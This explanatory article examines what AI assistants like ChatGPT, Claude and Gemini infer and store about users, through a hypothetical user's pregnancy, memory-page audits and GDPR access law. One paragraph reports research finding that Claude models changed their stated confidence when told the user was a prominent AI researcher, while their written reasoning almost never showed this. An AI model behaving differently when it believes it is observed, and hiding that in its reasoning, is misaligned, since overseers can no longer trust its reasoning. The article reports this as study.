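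The study also found that when a conversation offered little information about the user, the three models defaulted to someone male, European, middle-income and apolitical, although they held most of these assumptions with low confidence. Unused Google accounts had similar defaults, such as "Homeowners". Both systems can therefore treat someone as a particular kind of person before learning anything about her.

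There is better evidence that such patterns affect the model's answers. When Holmov and colleagues changed the pattern for income from middle to low, the model recommended cheaper travel. Across all the traits they tested in Llama, their edits changed the model's answer about the user 78 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent for random changes of the same size. The edits also changed answers about other traits, on average 37 per cent of the time. The model's assumptions therefore seem to be linked, so correcting one may change others.

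*Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (Yan, Wu and Le, 2026) compared conversations containing a demographic cue with matching ones without it. In five models, an internal signal correlated with how far the cue shifted the model's recommendations, with correlations of up to 0.87. Removing the signal often worked better than telling the model to ignore demographics. Adding "don't make assumptions about me" to her question might therefore protect Hanna less than she expects.

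Developers can study their own commercial models in the same way. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method that Anthropic used on its Claude models. One copy of the model turns activations into a written explanation, and a second copy tries to reconstruct the activations from that explanation alone. Training rewards explanations that make the reconstruction accurate. The explanations often mention the user's gender or occupation when these are apparent from the conversation.

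The method helped explain why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. The explanations suggested that the model had taken the user for a non-native speaker based on slight, misleading cues. The researchers traced the behaviour to faulty training data, which paired prompts translated into English with responses still in the original language.

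These explanations can also contain false details. For example, an explanation of a text about a historical dynasty might name a king whom the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general theme was usually right, and that claims were more likely to be true if they recurred at neighbouring words. The method is useful for forming hypotheses, but a user could not rely on it as a record of what the model had inferred about her.

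Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this reasoning may not show what they assume about the user. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues tested this in *User awareness in frontier models* by telling Claude models that they were talking to particular people. When the person was a well-known AI researcher, Claude was on average 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had said. The effect was small but statistically clear, and the written reasoning almost never revealed it. A second model checked 14,066 trials and found explicit mention of who the user was in 118 of them, less than 1 per cent.

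If Hanna asks about folic acid in a temporary chat with personalisation switched off, the model can still infer that she is pregnant. The inference disappears when the computation ends, though the model may make it again the next time she asks. In an ordinary chat, if the reply includes "congratulations on your pregnancy", those words are saved in her chat history, and dreaming may later turn them into a memory.

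### Model weights

A model's *weights* are the billions of numbers that determine how it turns its context into a reply. They are the same for every user and change only when the developer trains the model further. If Hanna leaves the "Improve the model for everyone" setting on, OpenAI may use her chats in that training. It may also use remembered information, so a false conclusion from dreaming could become training material. By default, OpenAI does not train on content from its business, education and healthcare workspaces.

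Training adjusts the weights slightly to make certain outputs more likely, and creates no entry under Hanna's name. Her chats would mostly strengthen general associations, such as the one between folic acid and pregnancy. A model can memorise a distinctive passage and repeat it, so the weights may contain something about her. But nobody can look her up in them, and turning the setting off later would not by itself undo earlier training.

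### Other assistants

Anthropic's programming assistant, Claude Code, keeps some of its memory in text files that accumulate facts about the user. Zhong and colleagues give the example of an index file that lists the user's name, pronouns, email address and employer in one line and points to a second file with more details. In their experiments, Claude read the index but never opened the second file, so a user who read everything in storage would have got the wrong idea of what Claude had used.

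Claude also had sources besides the files. In the version that Zhong and colleagues tested in mid-2026, Claude Code added the email address of the user's Anthropic account to the context. It could also come across her name in her project settings or personal files.

By spring 2025, Google's Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot and Meta AI could also carry details from one conversation to another. Meta had announced that its assistant would draw on people's Facebook and Instagram accounts as well, so it could have information about a user before she told it anything.

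### How this differs from an advertising profile

ChatGPT now has an advertising profile alongside its memory. OpenAI began testing ads in the United States in February 2026, and its *Ads in ChatGPT* explains that users who see ads can view the topics used to make them more relevant. When several ads are eligible, the system ranks them by factors including relevance and advertisers' bids. A topic such as baby products only makes some ads more likely to win this auction. If the user deletes the topic, the system can no longer use it to rank ads, but it can still choose ads based on the current conversation.

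A sentence in the assistant's memory has no such fixed effect. The model interprets "Hanna is probably pregnant" anew for each reply, together with her question and whatever else is in the context. The sentence might lead the model to warn her when she asks about wine and suggest a shorter flight when she plans a holiday, but not change its answer to a question about algebra. A new version of the model might respond differently to the same words. Neither Hanna nor even OpenAI could look up the sentence's effect in a table. They would have to run the model with and without the sentence and compare the answers.

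The contrast has exceptions. ChatGPT's age label works much like an advertising category, and Meta's Advantage+ can find an audience without the advertiser choosing one in detail. OpenAI's own ad system may use memories and past chats when personalisation is on, an option OpenAI did not initially offer in the European Economic Area, where Hanna lives. Still, deleting an ad topic removes something the auction was using, whereas if Hanna deletes the sentence about her pregnancy, the model can infer the pregnancy again from her next question about cheese.

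## What assistants' own memory and ad pages show, and what they omit

Hanna can see some of what ChatGPT holds about her without invoking any law. Her settings include a memory summary and, on plans with ads, ad controls. ChatGPT may also list, under an answer, some of the personal material it used.

### ChatGPT's memory summary

The memory summary is a short overview of what ChatGPT has synthesised about the user from past chats, covering subjects such as work, hobbies and travel. Hanna can type a correction, or highlight a passage and correct only that. She can also choose "Don't mention this again", which makes ChatGPT less likely to bring the subject up but leaves the original chat in place.

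OpenAI warns on its help page that the summary can leave out minor details, details that are "unsuitable for the summary", and anything ChatGPT took from sources it does not display individually.

The word "unsuitable" matters most to Hanna. OpenAI does not define it on that page, and a company might well consider a guess about a pregnancy unsuitable for display. If ChatGPT left the guess out for that reason, she would read an accurate account of her teaching and vegetarian cooking with no hint that anything was missing. Google's page showed few sensitive subjects, which left the same doubt about whether it was complete.

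Users also can't be sure that deletion removes everything. OpenAI says "Delete and turn off memory" removes the remembered information shown in the summary, but doesn't explain on the help page what happens to information the summary left out. To remove a single fact completely, a user may have to delete it from the summary, the saved memories, current and archived chats, uploaded files and connected apps.

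OpenAI had good reasons to move from a list of saved memories to a summary. People had to maintain the list themselves, and its notes could contradict each other. Thurrott's *OpenAI Is Improving How ChatGPT's Memory Works* quotes OpenAI's example of a user with one note about training for a marathon and another about a sprained ankle. After a few years, a user could have a long list of such notes, many of them out of date. The summary takes a minute to read, and ChatGPT revises the memory behind it over time. Most people will probably check a short page more often than an exhaustive one.

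Some users still wanted the list back. In *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, Deltarune objected that a summary interprets what the user said and so loses exact details, exceptions and priorities. Another user called saved memories "the database" and the summary "the dashboard", and feared that detailed notes about a business would shrink to "the user works in jewelry". Several had been using saved memories to store working instructions rather than to check a profile. But one complained that they could no longer tell what ChatGPT knew from what it was inferring, and that problem would affect Hanna too. On a list, she could find the sentence "is probably pregnant" and delete it. A summary might turn it into "interested in nutrition and family life", which she would have no reason to correct.

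A member of OpenAI's forum staff replied that the company did not intend the summary to replace saved memories. But OpenAI now calls the list of saved memories "legacy", and users who still have access to it must switch between the two systems. A readable summary that links to the underlying entries would meet both needs, if ChatGPT stores its synthesised memory in a form people can read.

### Sources under an answer

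When ChatGPT uses personal context, a "Sources" section may appear below the answer. It can list a past chat, a saved memory, a file, a connected email or a custom instruction (the user's standing direction on how ChatGPT should respond). The user can open some of these items, delete them or mark them as not relevant.

Sources comes closer than the summary to showing what ChatGPT actually used. If ChatGPT mistook Hanna's sister's scan appointment for Hanna's own and advised Hanna against taking her February flight, Sources might list the email about the appointment. Hanna could then open the email and see the mistake, even if the summary never mentioned the appointment.

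Sources shows the material ChatGPT used, but not what ChatGPT concluded from it. If Hanna got a warning about flying and Sources listed an old chat about soft cheese, she might not realize that ChatGPT had inferred she was pregnant. OpenAI also cautions that "Sources may not show every factor that shaped a response", but doesn't say how often factors are missing. If ChatGPT guesses that Hanna is pregnant from the wording of her current question, there may be no stored item to list. So an answer without Sources doesn't prove that ChatGPT assumed nothing about her.

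Sources are also awkward to use as evidence, because ChatGPT leaves them out of conversations shared by link. Hanna would have to take screenshots to show them to a researcher or a regulator.

### ChatGPT's ad controls

OpenAI shows ads only on its Free and Go plans, and gives those users a separate page of ad controls. "History" lists the ads they have viewed or interacted with, and "Topics" lists the subjects that help make ads more relevant. One switch turns off personalised ads, and another stops past chats and memory from influencing them. With personalisation off, ads still depend on the current chat. Users can clear their ad data without affecting their chats, although OpenAI may take up to 30 days to remove the data from its systems. The "About this ad" option in each ad's menu explains why the user is seeing that ad.

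These controls closely resemble the ones Google and Facebook offered, and they could have the same gaps. One possible gap is that the list of topics omits interests inferred from chats. Shortly before the launch, the entrepreneur Juozas Kaziukėnas found a way to open the settings panel, which then had an "Interests" tab. Search Engine Land's *A preview of ChatGPT's ad controls just surfaced* described the tab as storing preferences inferred from people's interactions with ads and their feedback. But OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) said the company also matched ads to past chats. If the list reflected only people's reactions to ads, a conversation about folic acid could influence the ads without adding a topic. OpenAI now describes Topics more broadly, so it may have closed this gap, or the early description may have been too narrow.

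Information from advertisers is more likely to be missing from History and Topics. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026) announced that advertisers could use custom audiences, which in online advertising are usually groups the advertiser defines, such as its existing customers. OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026) states that the company could receive information about purchases people make from advertisers. OpenAI does not mention either kind of data when it describes History and Topics. Similar data may explain the rehab ads in the AdFisher experiment. "About this ad" could fill the gap if its explanations named the advertiser's data, but OpenAI's help page does not describe how detailed those explanations are.

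Hanna has less to check for now, because when OpenAI brought ads to 31 European countries in late August 2026, it initially did not personalise them in the European Economic Area or Switzerland. Zoltan (2026) found in *Which AI Chatbots Show Ads?* that this was still the case on 6 December. Hanna's ads can therefore depend on her current chat, location, time of day and device type, but not on her memory or past chats.

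The restriction may not last, since OpenAI's European policy already allows personalised ads with the user's consent. According to the policy, OpenAI also collects information about Free and Go users' ad history and interests. It may therefore be keeping a record of how Hanna responds to ads, even though it does not yet personalise them.

### How other providers compare

Anthropic redesigned the memory of its assistant, Claude, in August 2026. Anthropic's *How does Claude's memory work?* explains that Claude now saves individual topics during a chat instead of summarising conversations after they end. Users can view everything Claude remembers "topic by topic" and edit or delete any of it, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic updates Claude's memory to enhance customization and protect sensitive topics* (2026). This is close to what the users on OpenAI's forum wanted, although only Anthropic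 can confirm that users see everything Claude remembers.

By default, Claude does not save sensitive subjects such as health, religion or political beliefs, though users can change this. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* lists information Claude never saves, including government identification numbers, criminal history and immigration status. If Hanna used Claude with the default settings and found no health entries, she would know the likely reason. But Claude can also search past chats, so it could still find her questions about folic acid and draw the same conclusion.

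Google's assistant, Gemini, has a page for information that people enter themselves or ask it to remember. The examples in Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* include "Remember that I don't own a car". Even a complete list of such requests can reveal nothing about Google's inferences. Users can also review and delete their past activity, but this record doesn't show what Gemini inferred from it (Google, 2026). By November 2026 Google had added a help page on viewing and managing a memory summary, so Gemini appears to be following ChatGPT. Hanna may not have access to any of these features, because *How Gemini Remembers You (and When It Won't)*, published by the software company behind MemoryPlugin, reports that Gemini's memory is unavailable in the European Economic Area, Britain and Switzerland.

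The providers differ more in how they use chats for advertising. The table follows Zoltan's comparison.

| Assistant | What can influence ads | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | The current chat and rough location; with personalisation, also past chats, memory and reactions to ads | Turn off personalisation, or only the use of past chats and memory |
| Microsoft Copilot | The current chat; with personalisation, also chat history, memories and other Microsoft data | Turn off personalisation |
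| Meta AI | Typed and spoken chats, except on topics Meta lists as sensitive | No switch |
| Gemini app | No ads, and Google does not use the chats for ads by default | Avoid connecting Gemini chats to Google's AI search |
| Claude | No ads | Nothing needed |

Meta's arrangement is the hardest for a user to follow. Meta AI shows no ads in the chat, but users' conversations with it can influence the ads they see on Facebook and Instagram. A user who checked only the assistant's settings would miss this. Meta does not use chats this way in the EU, Britain or South Korea.

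### An audit of five memory pages

A provider's description of its memory page can't show how much the page leaves out. Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) measured these omissions in *FORGETMENOT*, testing ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and the companion chatbot Replika in June and July 2026. They also considered Meta AI, but it dropped its long-term memory during the study.

The researchers invented two people and gave them 83 attributes, including names, birth dates, illnesses, income and drug use. They chose unusual values so that an assistant would be unlikely to guess them. Software used free accounts to hold ordinary conversations in these people's names, such as asking for help with an email or a household budget. The invented users mentioned their attributes in passing but never asked the assistant to remember them.

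Next, the researchers deleted the chats and kept the stored memory. They looked for the attributes by opening the memory page, by asking a general question such as "What do you remember about me?", and by asking about each attribute by name. A language model, GPT-4.1, compared the answers with the true values. It was right 99 per cent of the time on a sample of 500 answers that two people had also labelled.

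The table gives the percentage of the 83 attributes that each method revealed at least once. The gap is the difference in percentage points between the specific questions and the memory page. Some entries are calculated from the gaps and averages that Jarin and colleagues published.

| Assistant | Memory page | General question | Specific questions | All methods together | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
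| ChatGPT | 39.8 | 31.3 | 71.1 | 80.7 | 31.3 |
| Gemini | 0.0 | 16.9 | 30.1 | 33.7 | 30.1 |
| Copilot | 0.0 | 18.1 | 34.9 | 39.8 | 34.9 |
| Claude | 25.3 | 6.0 | 25.3 | 31.3 | 0.0 |
| Replika | 38.6 | 42.2 | 48.2 | 59.0 | 9.6 |
| Mean | 20.7 | 22.9 | 41.9 | 48.9 | 21.2 |

ChatGPT's page showed 33 attributes, about half of the 67 that the three methods found together. Copilot's page showed none of them, although Copilot could recall more than a third when asked. Gemini's count was also zero, but the researchers could not find the memory controls that Google's documentation described, so there may have been no page to inspect.

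Claude's page omitted five of the 26 attributes that the three methods together revealed, even though its gap was 0.0. The gap compares only totals, and the page and the specific questions each revealed 21 attributes. Attributes that appeared only on the page can cancel out others that appeared only in the answers. Claude's page still showed about four-fifths of what the researchers found, the highest share of the five assistants.

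Jarin and colleagues cleared ChatGPT's memory through the saved-memories page, which suggests that they were testing the old list that users wanted back, not the new summary. If so, the list showed its own entries exactly but left out much of what ChatGPT could recall. That would fit with dreaming, which works outside the list. Some of the hidden details might also have come from deleted chats that OpenAI had not finished removing. In either case, ChatGPT could use information that its page did not show.

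The audit measures what assistants store without displaying, but not what they infer, because the invented users had told the assistants every attribute. If Hanna had been one of those users, the researchers could have found that ChatGPT remembered her vegetarianism without listing it, but not that it had wrongly concluded she was pregnant, since they only asked about facts the users had disclosed. There is little reason to expect providers to display their guesses more fully than facts that users supplied, but the study gives no figure for guesses.

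Its figures also describe two invented people on free accounts during one summer. Anthropic replaced Claude's memory design a few weeks later, and OpenAI was still rolling out its own new design, so the gaps may have grown or shrunk since.

### Asking the assistant what it knows

OpenAI suggests that people who want more detail than the summary provides "just chat with the model". In the audit, asking a general question revealed fewer attributes than the memory page did for Claude (5 versus 21) and ChatGPT (26 versus 33). For Copilot, the question revealed 15 attributes, while the memory page showed none.

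Specific questions revealed much more, but a person has to know what to ask. Hanna would not ask whether ChatGPT had inferred that she was pregnant unless the possibility had already occurred to her. A denial would not settle the matter either, because specific questions to ChatGPT failed to bring out eight attributes that the page or the general answer had revealed. Its answers could also be inconsistent. When asked specific questions, it gave the true value at least once for 71 per cent of the attributes, but in only 35 per cent of its answers. Part of that difference may arise because ChatGPT remembered something about one invented person and not the other, but one answer of "I don't know" would still be unreliable.

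A positive answer was good evidence in the audit because the values were unusual. If an assistant names the right rare illness, it almost certainly got that information from the user's account. An inference is harder to verify this way. If ChatGPT tells Hanna that she is probably pregnant, it may be reporting a stored conclusion, or it may have looked through her old chats and reached that conclusion because she asked. Her question may also have suggested the answer.

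Asking ChatGPT could also change the profile, because a conversation about whether Hanna is pregnant gives it new material to remember. She can avoid this by using a temporary chat with personalisation switched on, which OpenAI says can draw on existing memories but does not create or update any. Asking questions this way is a reasonable method of finding things the memory page leaves out, but it cannot show that nothing else is there.

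### What remained after deletion

Jarin and colleagues also tested whether the assistants' own controls removed what the assistants remembered. They deleted the chats and stored memories, waited 48 hours and asked the specific questions again. For Gemini, they could delete only the chats. The table gives the percentage of individual answers that contained the true value. These figures are lower than the earlier ones because the earlier ones counted an attribute if it appeared even once.

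| Assistant | Chats deleted, memory kept | Chats and memory deleted |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 35.0 | 26.7 |
| Gemini | 10.3 | 0.0 |
| Copilot | 24.8 | 23.8 |
| Claude | 10.1 | 0.6 |
| Replika | about 26 | 13.4 |

Deletion worked almost completely for Claude. For Gemini, the researchers deleted only the chats in both tests. It then gave the true value in about a tenth of its answers in the first test and in none in the second, though other kinds of prompts still drew out a few details in the second. Clearing Copilot's memory page made hardly any difference, which is less surprising because the page had shown none of the attributes. ChatGPT still disclosed that one of its invented users had ulcerative colitis, as well as drug use and an estrangement from parents. A model might guess an attribute with few possible values, such as gender, but it is unlikely to name a particular bowel disease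 by chance.

The 48-hour wait leaves some doubt about how long the information lasted. OpenAI may take up to 30 days to remove deleted data from its systems, and it warns on its help page that changes to memory can take time to spread. Asking again a month later could have shown whether the details eventually disappeared. But OpenAI tells users that deleting a saved memory prevents ChatGPT from using it in future personalisation. If ChatGPT was still repeating the same facts two days later, either the deletion had not yet taken effect or ChatGPT was drawing on a copy that the saved-memories page did not control.

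## What the right of access obliges a provider to hand over

In Jarin and colleagues' audit, ChatGPT's memory page showed about half of the details the researchers recovered. Article 15 of the GDPR lets Hanna demand the personal data OpenAI processes about her, including data the memory page doesn't show. How much this helps her depends on whether an inference counts as personal data and whether OpenAI still has any data to copy when she asks.

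### What a request should produce

Hanna can make her request in an ordinary email, without citing Article 15 or giving a reason. In *FT v DW* (2023), a German dental patient wanted a copy of their records because they suspected malpractice. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, held that the patient was entitled to the copy even though they weren't trying to check how the dentist had handled personal data. The first copy is free, and OpenAI normally has one month to reply, which it can extend by two more if the request is complex.

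Under Article 15(1), OpenAI must first confirm whether it processes personal data about her. If it does, it must give her access to the data and tell her:

- the purposes for which it uses them
- the categories of data involved
- who has received them or will receive them
- how long it expects to keep them, or how it decides this
- that she can ask for correction or deletion, object, and complain to a regulator
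- where the data came from, if OpenAI did not collect them from her
- whether it makes certain automated decisions about her, and the logic behind them, which the right to an explanation covers.

The CJEU has interpreted some of these items strictly. In a 2023 case against the Austrian postal service, it held that people are entitled to know the actual recipients of their data, unless it is impossible to identify them or the request is unfounded or excessive. If Hanna had verified her age, OpenAI would therefore have to name Persona, the company that carried out the check, rather than just refer to "service providers".

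Learning the source of the data could help Hanna most. If ChatGPT concluded that she was pregnant after reading her sister's email, a reply that named the email would explain the mistake. But Article 15 requires the controller to disclose the source only of data it did not collect from the data subject. If ChatGPT drew the conclusion from Hanna's own chats, OpenAI could argue that the data came from her and that it owes her no further detail.

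Article 15(3) adds a right to a copy of the data. In another 2023 case, the Austrian credit agency CRIF had sent a man a summary of the data it held about him. The CJEU held that a copy must be a faithful and intelligible reproduction of all the data, and that it may have to include extracts from documents if the data would not make sense without them. ChatGPT's memory summary would not meet this standard if it left out data in the underlying memory. If that memory contained the words "is probably pregnant", OpenAI could not tell Hanna merely that it held information about her interest in nutrition.

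The copy shows Hanna's data as they were at about the time she asked. Dreaming revises ChatGPT's memory, so if it had replaced a conclusion from March by June, the old conclusion would probably be missing from a copy requested in July. But OpenAI could not delete an embarrassing entry to avoid disclosing it. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's data protection authorities, warns controllers against this in its Guidelines 01/2022 on the right of access.

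### Whether an inference is personal data

The main reason for doubt is *YS and Others*, which the CJEU decided in 2014 under the directive that preceded the GDPR. Three applicants for Dutch residence permits asked to see the "minute" on their case, an internal document in which an official sets out the applicant's details and analyses how the law applies to them. The Court held that the details, such as name, nationality and religion, were personal data, but that the legal analysis was not. The right of access exists partly to let people check whether data about them are accurate, and the Court reasoned that an applicant cannot check a legal analysis in this way.

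A company could argue by analogy that its assistant's conclusions are analysis and that only the facts behind them are data. Hanna would then receive her questions about cheese and folic acid, which she can already read in her chat history, but not the assistant's conclusion that she was pregnant.

The CJEU made that argument much harder to sustain in *Nowak* (2017). Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland, had failed an exam and wanted to see his script. The Court held that his answers and the examiner's comments were his personal data. It explained that personal data include information that is "not only objective but also subjective" (quoted in Nolte, Finck and Meding, 2025, *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models*). Information relates to a person if it is linked to them by its content, purpose or effect. The examiner's comments were linked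 to Nowak in all three ways, because they gave an opinion of his performance, were meant to assess it and could affect his career.

A stored note that Hanna is probably pregnant would pass the same test. It is about her, ChatGPT keeps it to tailor its answers, and it could change the advice she gets.

Later case law and guidance support this reading. In the CRIF case, the CJEU held that personal data include information produced by processing other data, such as an assessment of someone's creditworthiness. The EDPB's guidelines list inferred data among the data a person can obtain, including algorithmic results and the results of a "personalization or recommendation process". This closely describes what ChatGPT's memory contains. The guidelines do not bind courts, but the national authorities that would handle Hanna's complaint wrote them together.

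The CJEU has not overruled *YS*, so some doubt remains where a conclusion is mixed with the reasoning behind it. Suppose ChatGPT's memory contained the entry "Asks about soft cheese and folic acid, so probably pregnant; don't suggest wine". Hanna can easily check whether she is pregnant, which distinguishes the conclusion from the legal analysis in *YS*. OpenAI might argue that "don't suggest wine" is an instruction to its own software and not information about her. Hanna has a good answer under *Nowak*, because the instruction follows from a conclusion about her and affects how ChatGPT treats her.

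The ratings in Simon Willison's printout are harder to classify. If "bad interaction quality" describes his behavior, it resembles an examiner's comment. But if it describes how well ChatGPT answered, OpenAI could compare it to the exam questions in *Nowak*, which the Court did not regard as the candidate's personal data.

### Facebook's download tool in court

Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, spent years trying to obtain all the data Facebook held about him. When he made a new request in 2019, Meta referred him to its online tools, including his activity log, his advertising preferences page and a tool called "Access Your Data". A lower court found that these tools gave him only the data that Meta considered "relevant and interesting for the user".

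In November 2025, the Austrian Supreme Court held in *6 Ob 189/24y* (2025) that this was not enough. The right of access covers all personal data unless the GDPR provides an exception, and a controller can't decide for the user which data are worth seeing. Meta had also listed its tools and policy pages only as examples, so Schrems could not have known when he had found everything. The court left open whether a complete download tool could satisfy Article 15. The EDPB's guidelines accept such tools if they do not limit what people receive.

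Meta raised several objections, and the court rejected them all:

- **The missing data might not be personal.** The court followed the CJEU's view that personal data include information produced by processing.
- **Disclosure could harm other people's rights.** A controller may have to weigh those rights for particular items, but the court found a general reference to them meaningless when Meta had simply withheld whatever it considered irrelevant.
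- **Schrems had behaved excessively.** He had clicked "Why am I seeing this ad?" so quickly and often that Meta temporarily blocked the feature for him. The court held that this did not make his access request excessive.
- **Meta had already disclosed its sources.** One tool listed the third parties that had sent Meta data about Schrems, but not which data each had sent. He needed both to judge whether the transfers were lawful.

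ChatGPT's memory summary can leave out details that OpenAI considers "unsuitable". OpenAI may design its settings page that way, but under the judgment, if Hanna makes an access request, it cannot leave those details out of its response merely because it considers them unsuitable.

The ruling is less helpful on inferences themselves. Meta cited *YS* to argue that Schrems's purpose was illegitimate. The court replied that *YS* concerned an authority's draft decision, so the court did not need to decide how far *YS* protects a company's own analysis. The trial court also made findings about whether Meta's tools showed profiling data, but the appeal court did not adopt them. The Supreme Court thus ordered Meta to hand over all of Schrems's data without establishing that Meta was hiding any particular inference.

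noyb's *Austrian Supreme Court* (2025) describes the outcome more broadly. noyb, the campaign group that Schrems founded, reads the judgment as entitling any user to a full copy of their data. It also reports that the court rejected Meta's claims about trade secrets because Meta had not properly argued them. As the claimant's own organisation, noyb has an interest in a wide reading. The order itself applies only to Meta's handling of Schrems's data, although other users can rely on the same reasoning.

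A few weeks later, the German appeal court OLG München took a similar view. In *Ansprüche aufgrund der Nutzung von Drittanbieter-Tools durch Plattformbetreiber* (2025), a case about a platform's use of third-party tools, it held that a user was entitled to comprehensive information under Article 15.

Schrems's case also shows how hard the right of access can be to enforce. According to noyb, it lasted 11 years and cost more than €200,000, and he was awarded €500 in damages. Hanna could complain to a regulator for free, but if OpenAI resisted as Meta did, she might wait a long time for her data.

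### What Hanna could obtain from ChatGPT

None of these cases concerned an AI assistant. The table applies their reasoning to the places where ChatGPT might hold something about Hanna.

| Place | Example | Can she obtain it? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved memories | "Is vegetarian" | Likely | OpenAI stores the text under her account |
| Synthesised memory, including parts missing from the summary | "Is probably pregnant" | Likely | *Nowak* and the CRIF case cover opinions and results of processing |
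| Past chats and uploaded files | Her questions about folic acid | Likely | She supplied them and OpenAI stores them |
| Connected apps | Her sister's email | Partly | OpenAI can copy only what it has stored |
| Age label and ad topics | "Under 18" | Likely | OpenAI assigns them to her account |
| Ratings of conversations | "Bad interaction quality" | Disputed | They may describe ChatGPT's performance, not hers |
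| Activations | A guess made while answering | Out of reach after the reply | Nothing remains to copy |
| Model weights | Traces of her chats | Disputed, and hardly possible in practice | Regulators disagree, and nobody can look her up |

An access request can be worth making even if the settings page already shows the age label. If OpenAI stores a score, such as a 55 per cent probability that Hanna is a minor, that score is personal data about her, just like the probability that John is a gamer in Custers and Vrabec's example. The score would show her that OpenAI was unsure whether she was a minor. She would need a different right to learn how the model produced it.

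The right of access may also cover the model's written reasoning. If ChatGPT writes "the user seems to be pregnant" before it answers, and OpenAI keeps that text with the chat, the arguments about stored memories apply to it too. OpenAI has generally shown users only a summary of this reasoning, partly for competitive reasons, so it might well resist handing over the original.

### A guess that leaves nothing to copy

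Suppose Hanna asks in a temporary chat, with personalisation switched off, whether Roquefort is safe to eat. The model infers that she is pregnant and warns her about listeria. The activation pattern that represented this inference is gone once the reply is finished.

OpenAI arguably processed personal data about Hanna during those few seconds. The GDPR's definition of processing covers any operation performed on personal data, however brief, and data need not be stored to count as personal. The inference was about Hanna and changed the answer she received. But Article 15 gives her access only to data that OpenAI still has when it deals with her request.

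The GDPR also discourages OpenAI from keeping a record for her benefit. Recital 64 states that a controller should not retain personal data solely to be able to respond to potential requests. Recitals explain the law and do not create duties, but this one is consistent with the binding principle that controllers should keep no more data than they need. It is also sensible, because a permanent log of every guess a model made about its users' health, religion and sexuality would threaten their privacy more than most of the guesses themselves.

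An older CJEU case, *Rijkeboer* (2009), supports the opposite conclusion. A Dutch man asked the city of Rotterdam who had received his data over the previous two years. The city had kept records of these disclosures for only one year, although it kept the data themselves for much longer. The Court held that the right of access must extend to the past, and that such a short limit was not a fair balance unless keeping the records longer would be an excessive burden. Hanna could argue that OpenAI should likewise record its important inferences for as long as it keeps the chats they came from.

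The comparison is weak because an inference in a model's activations, unlike a disclosure to a named recipient, is not a separate event that someone can record. OpenAI would first have to work out which inferences the model had made.

Saving all the activations would not solve this problem. The GDPR requires controllers to answer in an intelligible form, and Hanna could learn nothing from the raw numbers. OpenAI would have to run a probe or a decoder to translate them, and these tools make mistakes. The result would also be a new statement about her, and Article 15 is more naturally read as giving access to existing data than as requiring controllers to create new data.

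But if OpenAI used such a probe for its own purposes, such as detecting users who might be minors or in distress, and stored the results, Hanna could request them as she could any other label. Whether the law covers an inference can therefore depend on how the provider has built its system. Hanna can still request the listeria warning itself for as long as OpenAI keeps the chat, and she may be able to guess from it what the model had assumed.

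### Whether model weights are personal data

Model weights persist, so the dispute is over whether they contain personal data. The data protection authorities of Hamburg and Denmark have argued that they do not. The Hamburg authority says training turns personal data into abstract mathematical representations and probabilities, and the Danish authority compares a model to a statistical report.

Nolte and colleagues disagree. They point out that the GDPR applies to information in any format, so a photograph stored as a file is still personal data even though nobody can read the file without software. Unlike a statistical report, a model can also respond to a person's name with details about them. Those details can be personal data even if they are wrong.

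They support their argument with an experiment on GPT-J, a small open model. They edited its weights to change its completion of a sentence about the US president's last name from "Trump" to "Macron". When they asked about the president in another way, the model still answered "Trump". The experiment is good evidence that a model's weights can contain a fact about a person. But Trump is one of the most written-about people in the world, and models are more likely to memorise text that appears often in their training data. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about whether a model would retain anything about someone who is rarely written about.

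The EDPB took a middle position in a 2024 opinion. It concluded that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, and that authorities should decide case by case, based on how likely it is that someone could extract personal data from the model. Nolte and colleagues think this sets a very high bar for developers who want to call a model anonymous. The EU's member states also seem to accept that models can contain personal data. A June 2026 draft of their position on the Digital Omnibus refers to personal data that may be "retained in the AI system or the AI model" (Council of the EU, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2026).

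Even if Hanna won this argument, she might gain little. OpenAI cannot search the weights for her name. Nolte and colleagues suggest that a provider could question the model about a person in many different ways, or invite that person to propose questions, and treat details that recur as more likely to be stored. The provider would have to warn the person that the search could not be complete and that the model might have invented some answers. Hanna could do much of this herself by asking ChatGPT about herself.

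The right also would not cover the general associations in the weights, such as the one between folic acid and pregnancy, because they are not about Hanna until the model applies them to her.

### When a provider can refuse or withhold data

Under Article 15(4), the right to a copy must not adversely affect the rights and freedoms of others. Recital 63 includes trade secrets among these, but adds that protecting them should not lead a controller to refuse all information. OpenAI might therefore withhold the design of its age-prediction model. It would find it harder to argue that the words "under 18" on Hanna's account were a trade secret, particularly since it already shows users their age category.

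Her sister's privacy is a more serious concern. Hanna has already read her sister's email, so a copy of it would reveal nothing new. But if ChatGPT had inferred from the email that the pregnancy was high-risk, that would be sensitive information about her sister, who may not want Hanna to know. OpenAI might have to remove that inference from Hanna's copy but still give her the rest.

A controller can also refuse or charge for a request that is manifestly unfounded or excessive. The CJEU considered what counts as excessive in *Brillen Rottler* (C-526/24), decided in March 2026. According to Inside Privacy's *EU Court Defines Limits to the GDPR Right of Access*, a man in Austria subscribed to a German optician's newsletter and asked for his data two weeks later. The optician refused, and he sought damages. The optician argued that he was known for making such requests to claim compensation.

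The Court held that even a first request can be excessive if the person makes it with abusive intent. HSF Kramer's *When does a first DSAR become excessive* explains that the controller must prove that intent, and that relevant circumstances include the person's conduct and how soon they made the request after providing their data. According to E+H's *Access, Abuse, Damages*, the Court also held that a breach of the right of access can itself give rise to damages, so a provider that wrongly refuses a request may have to pay them.

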